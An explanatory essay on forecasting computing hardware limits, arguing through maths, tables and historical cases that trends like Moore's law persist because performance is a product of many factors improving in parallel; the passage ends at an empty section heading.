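# Technological progress as the product of many parallel improvements, and what this means for forecasting hardware limits

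## Exponential trends and the S-curves beneath them

Some technologies keep improving for decades even though each method of improving them runs out. According to the parallel-improvement argument, this happens because overall performance is the product of several factors that engineers improve at the same time. When one factor reaches its limit, gains in the others still multiply the total, so the trend may slow but need not stop. The argument applies mostly to forecasts of computing hardware, where people have long predicted the end of progress from a limit on a single method, usually the shrinking of silicon transistors.

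The regularity of the improvement needs explaining. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) summarises results from Magee and colleagues, who followed 73 metrics in 28 fields of technology, from integrated circuits to electric motors. A metric here is whatever quantity one wants to forecast, such as transistors per chip. The metrics rose exponentially, though at annual rates that differed widely between fields.

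### Steady percentage growth

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. At an annual rate g, a metric that starts at Q₀ reaches

Q(t) = Q₀(1 + g)^t

after t years, and it doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Growth of 7% a year means a doubling time of about ten years; growth of 41% a year means two. Modest differences in doubling time become enormous if they last. Over twenty years, a metric that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold, and one that doubles every year grows about a millionfold.

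Forecasters usually plot such trends on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal additions, and an exponential trend hugs the bottom of the chart before shooting off the top. On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal multiplications: the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. The logarithm of the formula above is

log Q(t) = log Q₀ + t · log(1 + g),

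which is a straight line with slope log(1 + g). If the line bends downwards, the percentage rate has fallen. The metric may still be gaining more in absolute terms each year than it ever did, which is one reason why people looking at the same chart disagree about whether a trend has "ended".

Logarithms also turn products into sums, which makes it possible to work out how much each factor contributed to a trend. For example, a chip with twice the area and three times the density of an older one holds six times as many components, and log 6 = log 2 + log 3.

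### Chips and Moore's law

A transistor is a simple switch made from a semiconductor, usually silicon. NIST's *Semiconductor Glossary* defines a semiconductor as a material that can conduct or block electricity depending on small changes in voltage. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a thin piece of silicon that carries transistors, now often billions of them, and the wiring between them. Factories pattern chips by lithography, which Intel's *What are Semiconductors?* calls "printing with light". Light shines through a template called a mask and transfers the circuit pattern to a silicon disc called a wafer, which the factory later cuts into chips. Finer patterns produce smaller transistors.

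The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a "node" and names it after a length in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), but these names no longer correspond to any actual measurement. *The Node Is Nonsense* reports that when Intel introduced its 22-nanometre node in 2011, the transistors' gates (the parts that switch them on and off) were 26 nanometres long. Likewise, "2 nm" is only the name of the generation that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought into volume production in 2025. The number of transistors per square millimetre is a better measure of miniaturisation.

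Moore's law originally described the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, not the largest number that could fit. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) that adding components to a circuit spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also makes the circuit more likely to fail in manufacture. The cost per component is therefore lowest at some intermediate number, which changes over time and was about 50 in 1965. That number had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", and Moore saw no reason why it should not keep doing so for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975.

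The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Moore based his forecast on a line through only five points, from the years 1959 to 1964. One component in 1959, doubled every year, gives 64 in 1965 and 65,536 in 1975. Moore calculated that existing tolerances already allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit into about a quarter of a square inch without exotic new printing methods.

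How well the forecast did depends on which chip one counts. The lithographer Chris Mack, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, judges it very nearly right, because by 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components. The industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, in The Electrochemical Society Interface (2005), objects that this chip used a technology well outside the mainstream and puts the actual doubling time over the decade at 17 months. That is about a 130-fold gain in ten years, where Moore had expected a thousandfold, though the difference looks small on a logarithmic chart. In 1975 Moore revised the rate to a doubling every two years, which is what most people now mean by Moore's law. The cost of a transistor on a chip also fell, by Mack's figures, from $30 in 2015 dollars to roughly a billionth of a dollar in fifty years.

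### S-curves and experience curves

A single method of improvement rarely stays on a straight logarithmic line to the end. Its path tends to look like an S: it starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a limit. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) associates the slow start with niche uses and the flattening with performance bottlenecks and other constraints, and cites work that found the shape in 56 groups of technologies. According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), S-curves are also the growth curves that forecasters use most. The commonest formula is the logistic,

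Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))),

where L is the limit, t₀ the moment at which the metric reaches half of it, and k the growth rate at the very beginning. The growth rate at any later time is k(1 − Q/L). It therefore falls from the start, but imperceptibly at first: a technology at 1% of its limit still grows at 99% of its original rate, and one at half its limit grows at half that rate. (The Gompertz curve, the other common choice, is lopsided, with its steepest point at about 37% of the limit.)

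The limit L is hard to estimate from early data because a logistic curve is at first almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Even when the technology has reached a tenth of its limit, an exponential extrapolated from the start overshoots the true curve by only 11%, a gap that noisy data easily hide. Forecasters who want to know L early therefore need another source, which in computing hardware has usually been a physical calculation about the device then in use.

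The experience curve, also called the learning curve or Wright's law, leaves time out. It relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units that an industry has ever made. The engineer Theodore Paul Wright described it for aircraft in 1936. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, write it as

c(y) ∝ y^(−α),

where c is the cost of a unit and y the cumulative output. Each doubling of y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α). A typical value of that multiplier is 0.8, so the 200th item costs 80% as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64% as much. The early doublings come quickly and the later ones need ever larger amounts of production.

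Solar panels are the standard example. Their price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt between 1976 and 2019, and Our World in Data's *Learning curves* reports a fall of 20% per doubling of installed capacity. That figure is an average across published studies. The 1976 and 2019 prices alone imply a fall of about 24% for each of the nearly 21 doublings between them.

If cumulative production grows exponentially, as e^(rt), then cost falls exponentially over time, as e^(−αrt). A technology can therefore follow both a Moore-type law and a Wright-type law, and past data may not show which will hold if production growth slows. Regular decline is also far from universal. Our World in Data points out that bicycles, fridges and coal power plants have not become exponentially cheaper as companies made more of them. The famous trends are a selected group, so an explanation of why they last applies only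 to some technologies.

### Limits that did not end the trend

Engineers were forecasting the end of miniaturisation before Moore's law existed. In the conference paper *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices*, Wallmark and Marcus (1961) of the Radio Corporation of America concluded that for the devices themselves "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". The fuller version, *Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (Wallmark and Marcus, 1962), set the smallest workable device at about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) on a side. Below that size, random variation in the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties, the limited resolution of manufacturing, heat and cosmic rays would make a computer of 100,000 components break down more than once a month. The calculation assumed no spare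 parts to take over from failed ones, and in the abstract Wallmark and Marcus recommend redundancy as a way around the limit.

Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, made a more careful calculation for the MOS transistor, in which a voltage on the gate opens or closes a channel for current between two terminals, the source and the drain. A thin layer of silicon dioxide insulates the gate from the channel. If the channel is too short, the electrically depleted zones around the source and drain meet, and the gate can no longer stop the current. Engineers can shrink those zones by adding more impurities to the silicon, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field to open the channel, and at some field strength the insulating layer breaks down. From these constraints they derived a maximum of 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. They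 wrote that the industry, at its 1972 rate of growth, would reach this limit "within a decade", and that the number of devices per unit area "must level off".

Transistor density has since passed the predicted limits. The consultancy TechInsights estimates that TSMC's 2 nm process can fit 313 million transistors into a square millimetre (cited in Lifeboat Foundation, 2025). That figure is for the densest standard circuit blocks, and real chips also contain less dense ones. The estimate is still 300 to 3,000 times the maximum predicted in 1972, and each transistor takes up about one thirty-thousandth of the area of the smallest device Wallmark and Marcus thought possible.

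Both papers make a single-limit forecast, which predicts that a trend will end when one named factor reaches its limit. Hoeneisen and Mead stressed that they had considered only flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide, "as we know them today". Manufacturers later changed both the shape and the materials. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) describes how transistors with a raised fin allow a thicker insulating layer and leak less current. But part of Hoeneisen and Mead's calculation was too strict even for the old materials. They put the thinnest usable layer of silicon dioxide at 5 nanometres, but Hutcheson reports that by 2005 the industry was using layers fewer than ten atoms thick.

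These failures are weaker evidence for the parallel-improvement argument than they may seem. Density was predicted to stop rising but kept rising, which shows that a calculated limit can be too low or can apply to only one design. Other cases are needed to show whether a trend survives when one of its factors does stop improving.

People have predicted the end of Moore's law "repeatedly since its inception", according to *Quantum Computing's Classical Problem, Classical Computing's Quantum Problem* (2013). In *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, Zhang (2022) repeats the joke that the number of people who believe the law is dead doubles every two years. Zhang expects about twenty more years of high but gradually slowing growth.

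Extending a past trend can produce a badly wrong forecast. The semiconductor industry's own roadmap, a consensus of its experts, at first predicted processors running at 10 gigahertz (ten billion clock cycles per second) for the 45-nanometre node, but Markov notes that the actual processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. Faster chips had become too hot because Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, had stopped holding. The number of transistors per chip kept growing while clock speed stood still, so anyone who had treated the two as one trend would have been badly wrong about one of them. Markov blames such forecasts on assuming solutions long before anyone has developed them. Hutcheson, by contrast, criticises pessimists for reasoning from known facts and leaving no room for invention, and notes that the optimists had been right up to 2005.

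Moore partly held both views. In an interview that Physics World quotes, he recalled never seeing more than a couple of chip generations ahead before some kind of wall, "but those walls keep receding". Yet he saw no way around two obstacles, the speed of light and the size of atoms. According to Markov, atomic spacing limits even radical designs to one device per nanometre, or a trillion devices per square millimetre in a single flat layer. That is about 3,200 times the density of TSMC's 2 nm process, and doubling density every two years would reach that limit in a little over 23 years. Stacking layers or making larger chips would change the calculation. A forecaster who knows that transistors must eventually stop shrinking still has to find out how much of the trend came from shrinking them.

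## The argument, premise by premise

Jim Keller, who designed processors at AMD, Apple and Tesla before running chip engineering at Intel, made the parallel-improvement argument in a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jim Keller*. He said that Moore's law, which people think of only as transistors getting smaller, rests on "literally thousands of innovations", and almost every one has its own curve of diminishing returns. Together these curves have so far produced exponential progress. An expert who works on one innovation can see its plateau and will probably announce that progress is over, while other engineers are working on different innovations.

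Earlier in the interview, Keller gives an example from his own field. A program reaches a decision about once every six instructions, and a fast processor has to predict the outcome so that it can start on later instructions early. Twenty years before, processors predicted that each decision would go the same way as last time, and were right 85% of the time. Adding a small counter raised this to 92%. Modern designs use something closer to a neural network and reach about 99%. An engineer who knew only the original method could have shown, correctly, that it had reached its limit. The better predictions required far more storage on the chip: 85% took about a thousand bits, and 99% takes tens of millions. This was practical only because other people had made transistors so cheap.

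Keller had given a longer version at Berkeley in 2019, which survives in a machine transcript, rencryptofish's *jim keller* (2021). In that talk, he attributed the expert's mistake to attention, because people who know a technology very well are acutely aware of the curve they are standing on. He gave the example of an Intel scientist who once told the Wall Street Journal that the company was not sure it could push the technology much further. By the time of the talk, the same scientist was leading the definition of Intel's 7-nanometre transistor. Keller was an Intel executive when he told this story, and it is weak evidence of how often specialists are wrong. A specialist who had warned that heat would stop the rise of clock speeds would have been right.

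It is also not always clear which trend Keller was defending. The abstract of the talk, in insideHPC's *Moore's Law is Not Dead* (2019), attributes the growth in transistor counts to innovations in manufacturing, circuit design, processor architecture and software. Better software makes a computer more useful but does not add transistors to the chip. In the interview, Keller gave the doubling of transistors as the original law and a doubling of performance "every two or three years" as a working version. Slashdot's *Moore's Law Isn't Dead, But Needs a New and Broader Interpretation* likewise notes that the case rests partly on redefining the law. This matters for the dispute with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who declares the law over after fifty years in *The End of Moore's Law*. Brooks is referring to what manufacturers put on silicon wafers, and he expects the law's end to open up other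 opportunities. Someone could agree with him and still expect computers to keep getting faster.

Once the metric is fixed, the argument has three premises:

1. The metric is a product of many factors.
2. The factors reach their limits at different times.
3. As some factors run out, others keep improving or new ones arrive.

### Whether the metric is a product

In symbols, premise 1 is

M = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ,

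where M is the metric and the F's are the factors. Doubling any one factor doubles M, provided that the others stay where they are.

The speed of a single processor core is a simple case. Instructions per second equal clock cycles per second times instructions completed per cycle. At Berkeley, Keller compared an early 5-megahertz processor with a current one running at 4.2 gigahertz and put the total gain in performance at 14,000-fold. The clock contributed 840-fold, which leaves about 17-fold for instructions per cycle. (Keller elsewhere puts the latter at only about tenfold, so these are rough numbers.)

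Keller's forecast for transistor density has the same form. Keller had asked Intel's engineers for a path to a hundredfold increase, and after a few weeks they came back, disappointed, with fifty. According to PCGamesN's *Intel's Jim Keller*, the first step was to place the transistors' fins closer together, for a gain of about threefold. Keller credited the next step, replacing the fins with nanowires, with another doubling. That leaves roughly eightfold to come from stacking transistors, wafers and finished chips on top of one another. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of what Keller called shrinking was therefore stacking. (From the 100 million transistors per square millimetre that Keller quoted in 2019 to the estimate for TSMC's 2 nm process, density rose about threefold.)

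Evidence that the parts add instead of multiplying would refute premise 1. For instance, the time a computer takes to do a task is the sum of the times for its steps, and speeding up one step doesn't shorten the others. A more awkward objection is that the product form is too easy to get, since anyone can write any positive quantity as a product. Operations per second equal operations per joule times joules per second, and this would be true even if nobody could improve either number without worsening the other.

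The premise is therefore interesting only if engineers can improve one factor without losing as much on another, and Keller's figures show that this is only partly true. Clock speed rose about a thousandfold over the decades, but memory did not keep up, so the wait for data became about a hundred times longer when counted in clock cycles. At 4 gigahertz, a wait of 100 nanoseconds lasts 400 cycles. A faster clock thus tends to reduce the number of instructions completed per cycle, and designers use much of their extra circuitry to make up for that loss. The factors still multiply, but a forecaster who multiplies their separate gains as if they were independent will overestimate the total.

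### Whether the limits come at different times

If most of the factors stalled together, premise 2 would be false. Some factors did stall together when Dennard scaling ended. insideHPC lists both transistor performance and power among the things showing diminishing returns. But density kept improving, so at least some of the limits arrived at different times.

The main difficulty is counting the factors, because thousands of innovations need not mean thousands of factors or thousands of separate limits. In the interview Keller lists equipment, optics, chemistry, physics, materials science and metallurgy, and most of the work in these fields has the same aim of making transistors smaller. The Berkeley talk gives an example. Chipmakers used to lay each layer of metal wiring over the bumps left by the one below, and the bumps grew until the metal became too thin. Then someone worked out how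 to grow a layer of oxide over the wiring and grind it flat, which made much taller stacks possible. This breakthrough removed an obstacle to density but did not add a new factor to the product.

All such innovations reach the same limit when the transistor is only a few atoms across, even if the people improving the optics and the chemistry still have plenty of ideas. Keller put a modern transistor at about 1,000 atoms on each side and said that quantum effects set in at between two and ten. He pointed out that a transistor of 10 by 10 by 10 atoms would be a million times smaller by volume. On a single flat layer, where only the footprint counts, 10,000 times as many would fit.

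Limits that look separate sometimes depend on each other. Branch prediction, or guessing the outcome of decisions in a program, is an algorithmic problem, but raising its accuracy from 85% to 99% took at least ten thousand times as much storage. If transistors had stopped getting cheaper, that improvement would have stopped long before anyone ran out of clever methods. A forecast should therefore count only the factors that could keep improving if the others stopped, and there are far fewer of these than there are inventions.

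### Whether something else keeps improving

Premise 3 has two halves. The safer one concerns existing factors that still have headroom, meaning they can improve further before reaching their limits. Premise 2 guarantees some headroom, but not that anyone will use it, because engineers have to do the work and companies have to pay for it.

"If you think it's running out of gas, it will," Keller told the Berkeley audience about Moore's law. He was thinking of design teams, which need years to prepare for a chip with twice as many transistors. At Intel, some groups had doubled in size when the transistor count doubled, because their tools had not kept pace. A team that expects Moore's law to end will not be ready to use the extra transistors if they arrive. This is sensible advice for a chip company, but it is very weak evidence that Moore's law will continue, because the harm of being unprepared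 for more transistors does not make them more likely to arrive.

The other half, that new factors arrive, has held up well in the past. An article from Tufts University says that in 2003 Moore still considered the change from flat to three-dimensional transistors a "radical idea". Less than two decades later, manufacturers had made trillions of three-dimensional transistors. A forecast based only on methods that were ready in 2003 would have missed them.

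Evidence against premise 3 would be a long period in which factors ran out and nothing replaced them, even though companies kept investing. But unless someone says beforehand how many years count as long, a defender can always answer that the next idea is on its way. A forecaster can estimate the headroom of a known factor, though the estimate may be wrong. For an unknown factor, the forecaster knows only that inventions have turned up before, which is no reason to expect the next one to be large enough or come in time.

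### Three conclusions that people run together

The most modest conclusion is that the trend outlives any one factor, though perhaps at a slower pace. It needs premises 1 and 2 and the safer half of premise 3: the metric is a product, the limits are staggered, and people keep working on the factors that remain. The exception is the last factor to run out, because the trend ends with it if no new factors arrive. This conclusion answers most single-limit forecasts, but not all of them, because the factor that hits its limit may have been supplying nearly all of the growth. In the case of core speed, most of the 14,000-fold gain came from the clock, and Keller acknowledged that performance became harder to raise once the clock stalled.

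The three premises are not enough to establish the stronger conclusion that the trend continues at the same rate. The growth rate of a product, measured as the slope on a logarithmic chart, is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. When one factor stops improving, the sum falls unless the others speed up or new ones make up the difference. The premise that others keep improving does not imply that they improve faster than before, so the stronger conclusion needs a fourth premise, that these additional gains are as large as the losses.

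Keller's own numbers do not support that extra premise. In the interview he gave the current pace as a shrink to 0.6 of the previous area every two years, and added that this "is not .5". The same area then holds 1/0.6, or 1.67, times as many transistors, so the count doubles every 2.7 years, about a quarter slower than in the 1975 version of Moore's law. At this pace the fiftyfold gain would take 15 years and the hundredfold gain 18. Doubling "every two or three years" also covers a wide range of outcomes, from 32-fold over 15 years at the slower pace to about 180-fold at the faster one. A straight line on a chart can make past progress look steadier than it was. Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* observes that the familiar plot of transistor counts hides some significant discontinuities.

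The strongest conclusion is that the trend has no end. If there are finitely many factors and each has a limit, their product has a limit too, so an endless trend would need new factors forever. Those factors would also have to be large enough for their product to grow without limit. Suppose one innovation doubles the metric, the next multiplies it by √2, the one after by the fourth root of 2, and so on, each contributing half as much on the logarithmic scale as the last. The improvements never stop, but the metric never exceeds four times its starting value.

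Hardly anyone defends this premise when pressed. In the interview, Keller expected another 10 or 20 years of shrinking, and the journalist Sarah Wells reports that at a conference he gave Moore's law at least 30 more years. When the interviewer asked whether exponential improvement would go on indefinitely, Keller wondered what "an exponential of a million" would even mean. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline*, which is about whole economies, comes closer to defending the premise. It grants that exponential growth cannot last forever in theory, but argues that the hard limits are so distant that they can be treated as infinite for most practical purposes. That may be right about an economy, where money can move from one technology to another, but it is much less plausible for transistors per square millimetre.

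### Kurzweil's succession of technologies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also explains long exponential trends with many S-curves, but in his account they come one after another. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years before 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year after that. Five technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms, produced this growth in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each followed an S-curve, and as one approached its limit, the next took over.

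In this picture the metric at any moment is roughly that of the best technology available,

M = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

where each T is the performance of one technology. Nothing multiplies. When transistors replaced vacuum tubes, the years spent perfecting the tubes did not make transistors faster. A succession can therefore fail in a way that a product cannot: if no successor is ready when the current technology flattens, growth stops, however many successful handovers came before. A product slows down and carries on with the factors it has left. Successors also tend to start from behind. Keller remarked that a completely new design usually begins below the peak of the old one and only later overtakes it.

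Kurzweil did know about multiplication. The essay points out that "Independent innovations multiply each other's effect", and gives a circuit advance, better wiring and a processor innovation as examples. But the mathematical model in the essay does not use this. It makes computing power V proportional to accumulated knowledge W, and makes knowledge grow at a rate proportional to V, so that

dW/dt = kW,

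where k is a constant. The solution is an exponential. It comes from feedback, because better computers help people to design better computers, and it would come out the same with a single factor. Kurzweil then adds rising expenditure to make the growth rate itself increase.

Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, and that three-dimensional circuits would then take over. This is the sort of prediction Keller complains about. In 2019, Keller told his audience that the tops of transistor fins were still more than 100 atoms wide. In the essay, Kurzweil also expects the limits of matter and energy to become an issue for growth in computing within a couple of centuries.

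The two explanations are compatible. Flat transistors gave way to fins, and fins to nanowires, but this succession all took place within one factor, density, which multiplies with chip area. Keller does not always distinguish the two explanations. At Berkeley he illustrated the cascade of curves with telephones, which went from rotary dials to push buttons to touch screens. That is a good example of succession, but each design replaced the one before it, so their benefits do not multiply.

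### Denning and Lewis on chips, systems and markets

The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis also explain the trend by more than one process in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (2017). They find exponential growth at three levels: the chip, the complete computer system, and the community of people who adopt it. A faster chip is little use in a system with slow memory or inadequate cooling. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, and manufacturers cannot pay for the next generation of factories unless the market grows.

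Denning and Lewis argue that growth must be exponential at all three levels, because otherwise the slow level becomes a bottleneck for the rest. This is almost the reverse of Keller's argument, in which having many factors makes the trend sturdier because the others can continue when one stops. When levels all depend on each other, each added level is another that can hold back the rest. Denning and Lewis are nevertheless optimistic, because they expect companies to keep jumping from one technology to the next as each reaches diminishing returns. That brings them closer to Kurzweil than to Keller.

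### When small S-curves make one large one

A commenter in the forum discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that many S-curves can also add up to one big S-curve. The discussion was about world economic growth over thousands of years, but the point applies to chips as well. Showing that a trend consists of many small S-curves does not show that it will stay exponential.

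The objection is correct, and a small example shows why. Suppose that ten innovations each follow an S-curve and each eventually doubles the metric. On a logarithmic scale, their contributions add. If engineers introduce one every two years, the total follows a nearly straight line for about twenty years, as in Moore's law. If a few arrive early, most arrive in the middle and a few arrive late, the total follows one large S-curve. The metric ends up 1,024 times higher in both cases, and the individual curves are identical, so we can't infer the shape of the total from them without knowing when the innovations arrive.

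The same commenter suspected that the S-curves vary greatly in size and that a few of them account for most of the change. If so, the word "thousands" in Keller's argument is misleading. Another participant replied that productivity in semiconductors, agriculture and batteries has improved fairly continuously for decades. That is a fair reply to the idea that industries rise in one quick burst, but it is weaker against a large, slow S-curve, which would also look continuous for decades.

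Exponential growth eventually turns into an S-curve, but forecasters can't infer from this when the curve will bend, or assume that it is about to. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives the example of forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power would level off, while its growth continued. To date the bend, a forecaster would need to know how much more improvement each remaining factor can provide and how fast new factors are arriving.

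## What multiplication implies: slower growth, smooth trends and eventual limits

Both quantities enter the forecast through logarithms. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the growth rates of the factors of P = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ add:

g = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ,

where g is the slope of ln P and each gᵢ is the slope of ln fᵢ. A factor that grows 10% a year has a slope of ln 1.10, or 0.095. The log share of a factor is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain, and over a single year that is simply gᵢ/g. Here are five factors that grow at different speeds:

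| Growth of the factor | Slope | Log share | Doubling time of the metric if this factor stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 0.095 | 29% | 3.0 years |
| 8% a year | 0.077 | 23% | 2.8 years |
| 7% a year | 0.068 | 21% | 2.7 years |
| 5% a year | 0.049 | 15% | 2.5 years |
| 4% a year | 0.039 | 12% | 2.4 years |

Together the five factors raise the metric by 38.8% a year, which doubles it every 2.1 years. Their individual percentages add up to only 34 because each factor also multiplies the gains of the others. If a factor with log share s stops improving, the growth rate falls from g to g(1 − s) and the doubling time lengthens from T to T/(1 − s). Losing the largest factor therefore slows the trend by 29%.

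The slower trend still falls far behind. After twenty years the metric is 105 times higher, compared with 705 times higher if all five factors had kept improving. If every factor but the smallest stopped, the metric would keep doubling, but only every 18 years.

Growth slows much more when the factor that stalls had contributed a large share of it. In Keller's example of core speed, clock speed rose 840-fold, which accounts for 71% of the total gain on a log scale. When the clock stalled, the remaining factor could sustain only 29% of the average past growth rate, so the doubling time became more than three times as long.

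That calculation uses the factor's share of growth over the whole history, but a forecast should use its share of current growth, which can be very different. A factor on an S-curve slows down well before it reaches its limit, so by the time experts call it exhausted, it may be contributing very little. In that case, most of the slowdown is already in the recent trend, and a forecaster who subtracts the factor's historical share from that trend will count the loss twice.

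### Why a finite product levels off

If each factor has a limit Lᵢ, the metric can never exceed L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ. The maximum remaining gain is the product of the factors' headroom, where each factor's headroom is the ratio of its limit to its current value.

Suppose each of the five factors above can double once more and then stops improving. The metric can then rise at most 32-fold. It grows at its current rate for the first 7.3 years, rising 11-fold. Then the fastest factor reaches its limit, the others follow one by one, and the remaining threefold gain takes more than ten years. Someone who divided the total headroom by the current growth rate would expect the trend to last 10.6 years, but growth starts to slow after 7.3 years and doesn't end until 17.7.

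A long exponential trend is still possible if new improvements keep arriving. Let r improvements arrive each year, and let each multiply the metric by m. After t years they have multiplied it by m^(rt), so the growth rate is

g = r × ln m.

A metric that doubles every two years has g = 0.347. The number of improvements this requires depends heavily on their size:

| Gain from each improvement | Arrivals needed for a two-year doubling |
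|---|---|
| 1% | 35 a year |
| 5% | 7 a year |
| 50% | one every 14 months |
| 100% | one every 2 years |
| 900% (tenfold) | one every 6.6 years |

If the typical gain shrinks from 5% to 1%, engineers have to find improvements about five times as often to keep the trend going. The number of innovations is also a poor measure of progress on its own, because splitting one 10% improvement into two of about 5% doubles r and halves ln m, which leaves the trend unchanged.

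The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the NanoGPT speedrun, a recorded series of improvements by volunteers who compete to train a fixed language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps, or an average gain of 4.4% per step. Record 78 dates from March 2026, so there were roughly 40 steps a year, enough to halve the training time every five months.

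Successive ratios of training times always multiply to the total, so it is not a finding that these steps do. The record does show that a large gain can consist of many small ones, and roughly how much work they took. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that each 1% speedup took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate the whole gain took some 5,600 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, but r clearly depends on how much work people put in, and the mathematics does not require it to stay constant.

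### Does a smooth trend imply many contributions?

A trend made of many independent contributions should be smoother than one made of few. Suppose that N contributions each add an average of μ to the yearly growth rate, with standard deviation s. The average growth is Nμ. Variances of independent quantities add, so the standard deviation of growth is s√N, and the fluctuation relative to the average is

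s / (μ√N).

If a single contribution varies from year to year by as much as its average, the combined contribution of four varies by 50% of its average, that of 25 by 20%, and that of 10,000 by 1%.

This calculation assumes that all contributions are equally large. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, worked out what happens when they are not, using the firms in an economy as the example. Each firm's variance then counts in proportion to the square of its share. The same applies to a product if each contribution fluctuates in proportion to its size, with log shares w in place of the firms' shares of output:

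(s/μ) × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²).

If one innovation supplies half the growth and fifty others supply 1% each, the trend is no smoother than if four innovations contributed equally. In Gabaix's example, a million equal and independent firms whose productivity varied by 12% a year would make the economy vary by only 0.012%. With the actual sizes of American firms in 2008, the figure is 0.63%, about what 360 equal firms would produce.

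Correlation weakens the averaging in a different way. If every pair of contributions has correlation ρ, whatever the reason, the relative fluctuation becomes

(s/μ) × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, leaving the first. With a correlation of only 0.1, even an unlimited number of contributions can't make the trend smoother than ten independent ones would.

So how smooth are the famous trends? Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost for each of 66 technologies and the standard deviation around it. If improvements of equal size arrived at random, r times a year on average, the number per year would have a standard deviation of √r and growth would fluctuate by 1/√r of its average. One can then work backwards from the fluctuations to r, and from r to the size of each improvement:

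| Technology | Average yearly fall (log) | Standard deviation | Implied improvements a year | Implied cost cut from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.3 | 11% |
| Hard disk drives | 0.58 | 0.32 | 3.3 | 16% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 27% |
| Solar panels | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 20% |

The last two columns are not real counts. Some of the series record prices instead of costs, which adds noise and makes the implied number of improvements too low. Still, a thousand equal and independent improvements a year would make growth vary by about 3%, whereas the cost of transistors varied by 48%. The smoothness of the trend is therefore not evidence for Keller's thousands of innovations, though they may well exist.

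Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies which improve faster are noisier, which they had no reason to expect. One way to interpret this is with the arrival formula, in which the standard deviation rises as the square root of the improvement rate if fast technologies receive more improvements of the same size, and in direct proportion to it if they receive equally many but larger ones. The fitted exponent is 0.72, about midway between the 0.5 and 1 expected in these two cases, so larger improvements probably account for part of the difference between fast and slow technologies.

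Even a trend that really is smooth may have few contributions behind it, because its inputs may grow smoothly. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) find that many measures of AI progress have grown exponentially at roughly constant rates over long periods, and they explain the rates by growth in computing resources and the number of researchers. Steady growth in money and people could produce a steady trend even if they were all devoted to the same method.

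Planning could also explain steady growth. The chip industry used Moore's law to schedule its research and development, according to *The real cost of sequencing*. If engineers who fall short on one improvement push harder on the next, the contributions become negatively correlated and their fluctuations partly cancel. Two contributions with a correlation of −0.5 produce growth as steady as four independent ones.

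A technology's design also affects how smoothly its cost falls. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, where component costs add instead of multiplying, smoothness depends on how many components share the slowest rate of improvement. In their simulations of several seven-component designs, the total cost fell steadily when four components shared the slowest rate. When only one was slowest, it came to dominate the total cost, which then fell in large drops separated by long pauses.

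Some trends also look smoother than they are. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, took the densest chip made each year by Fairchild and later by Intel, from 1959 to 2013. They found six waves of growth, in each of which density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. A three-year pause in a trend that doubles every 33 months leaves the metric at about half its expected value. On a logarithmic chart spanning a ten-millionfold gain, that shortfall is only about one-twentieth of the chart's height.

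The waves may be less distinct than this suggests. The procedure for finding them favoured flat stretches, and six S-curves have 18 adjustable parameters, fitted to at most 55 yearly data points. They still scored better than a simple exponential with one change of rate on a statistical measure that penalises extra parameters. One company's product releases are also bound to be more uneven than the progress of a whole industry. But if the steps are real, Moore's law was made up of a few large waves, and it looked smooth mostly because of the scale of the chart.

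### Staggered S-curves before and after the last arrival

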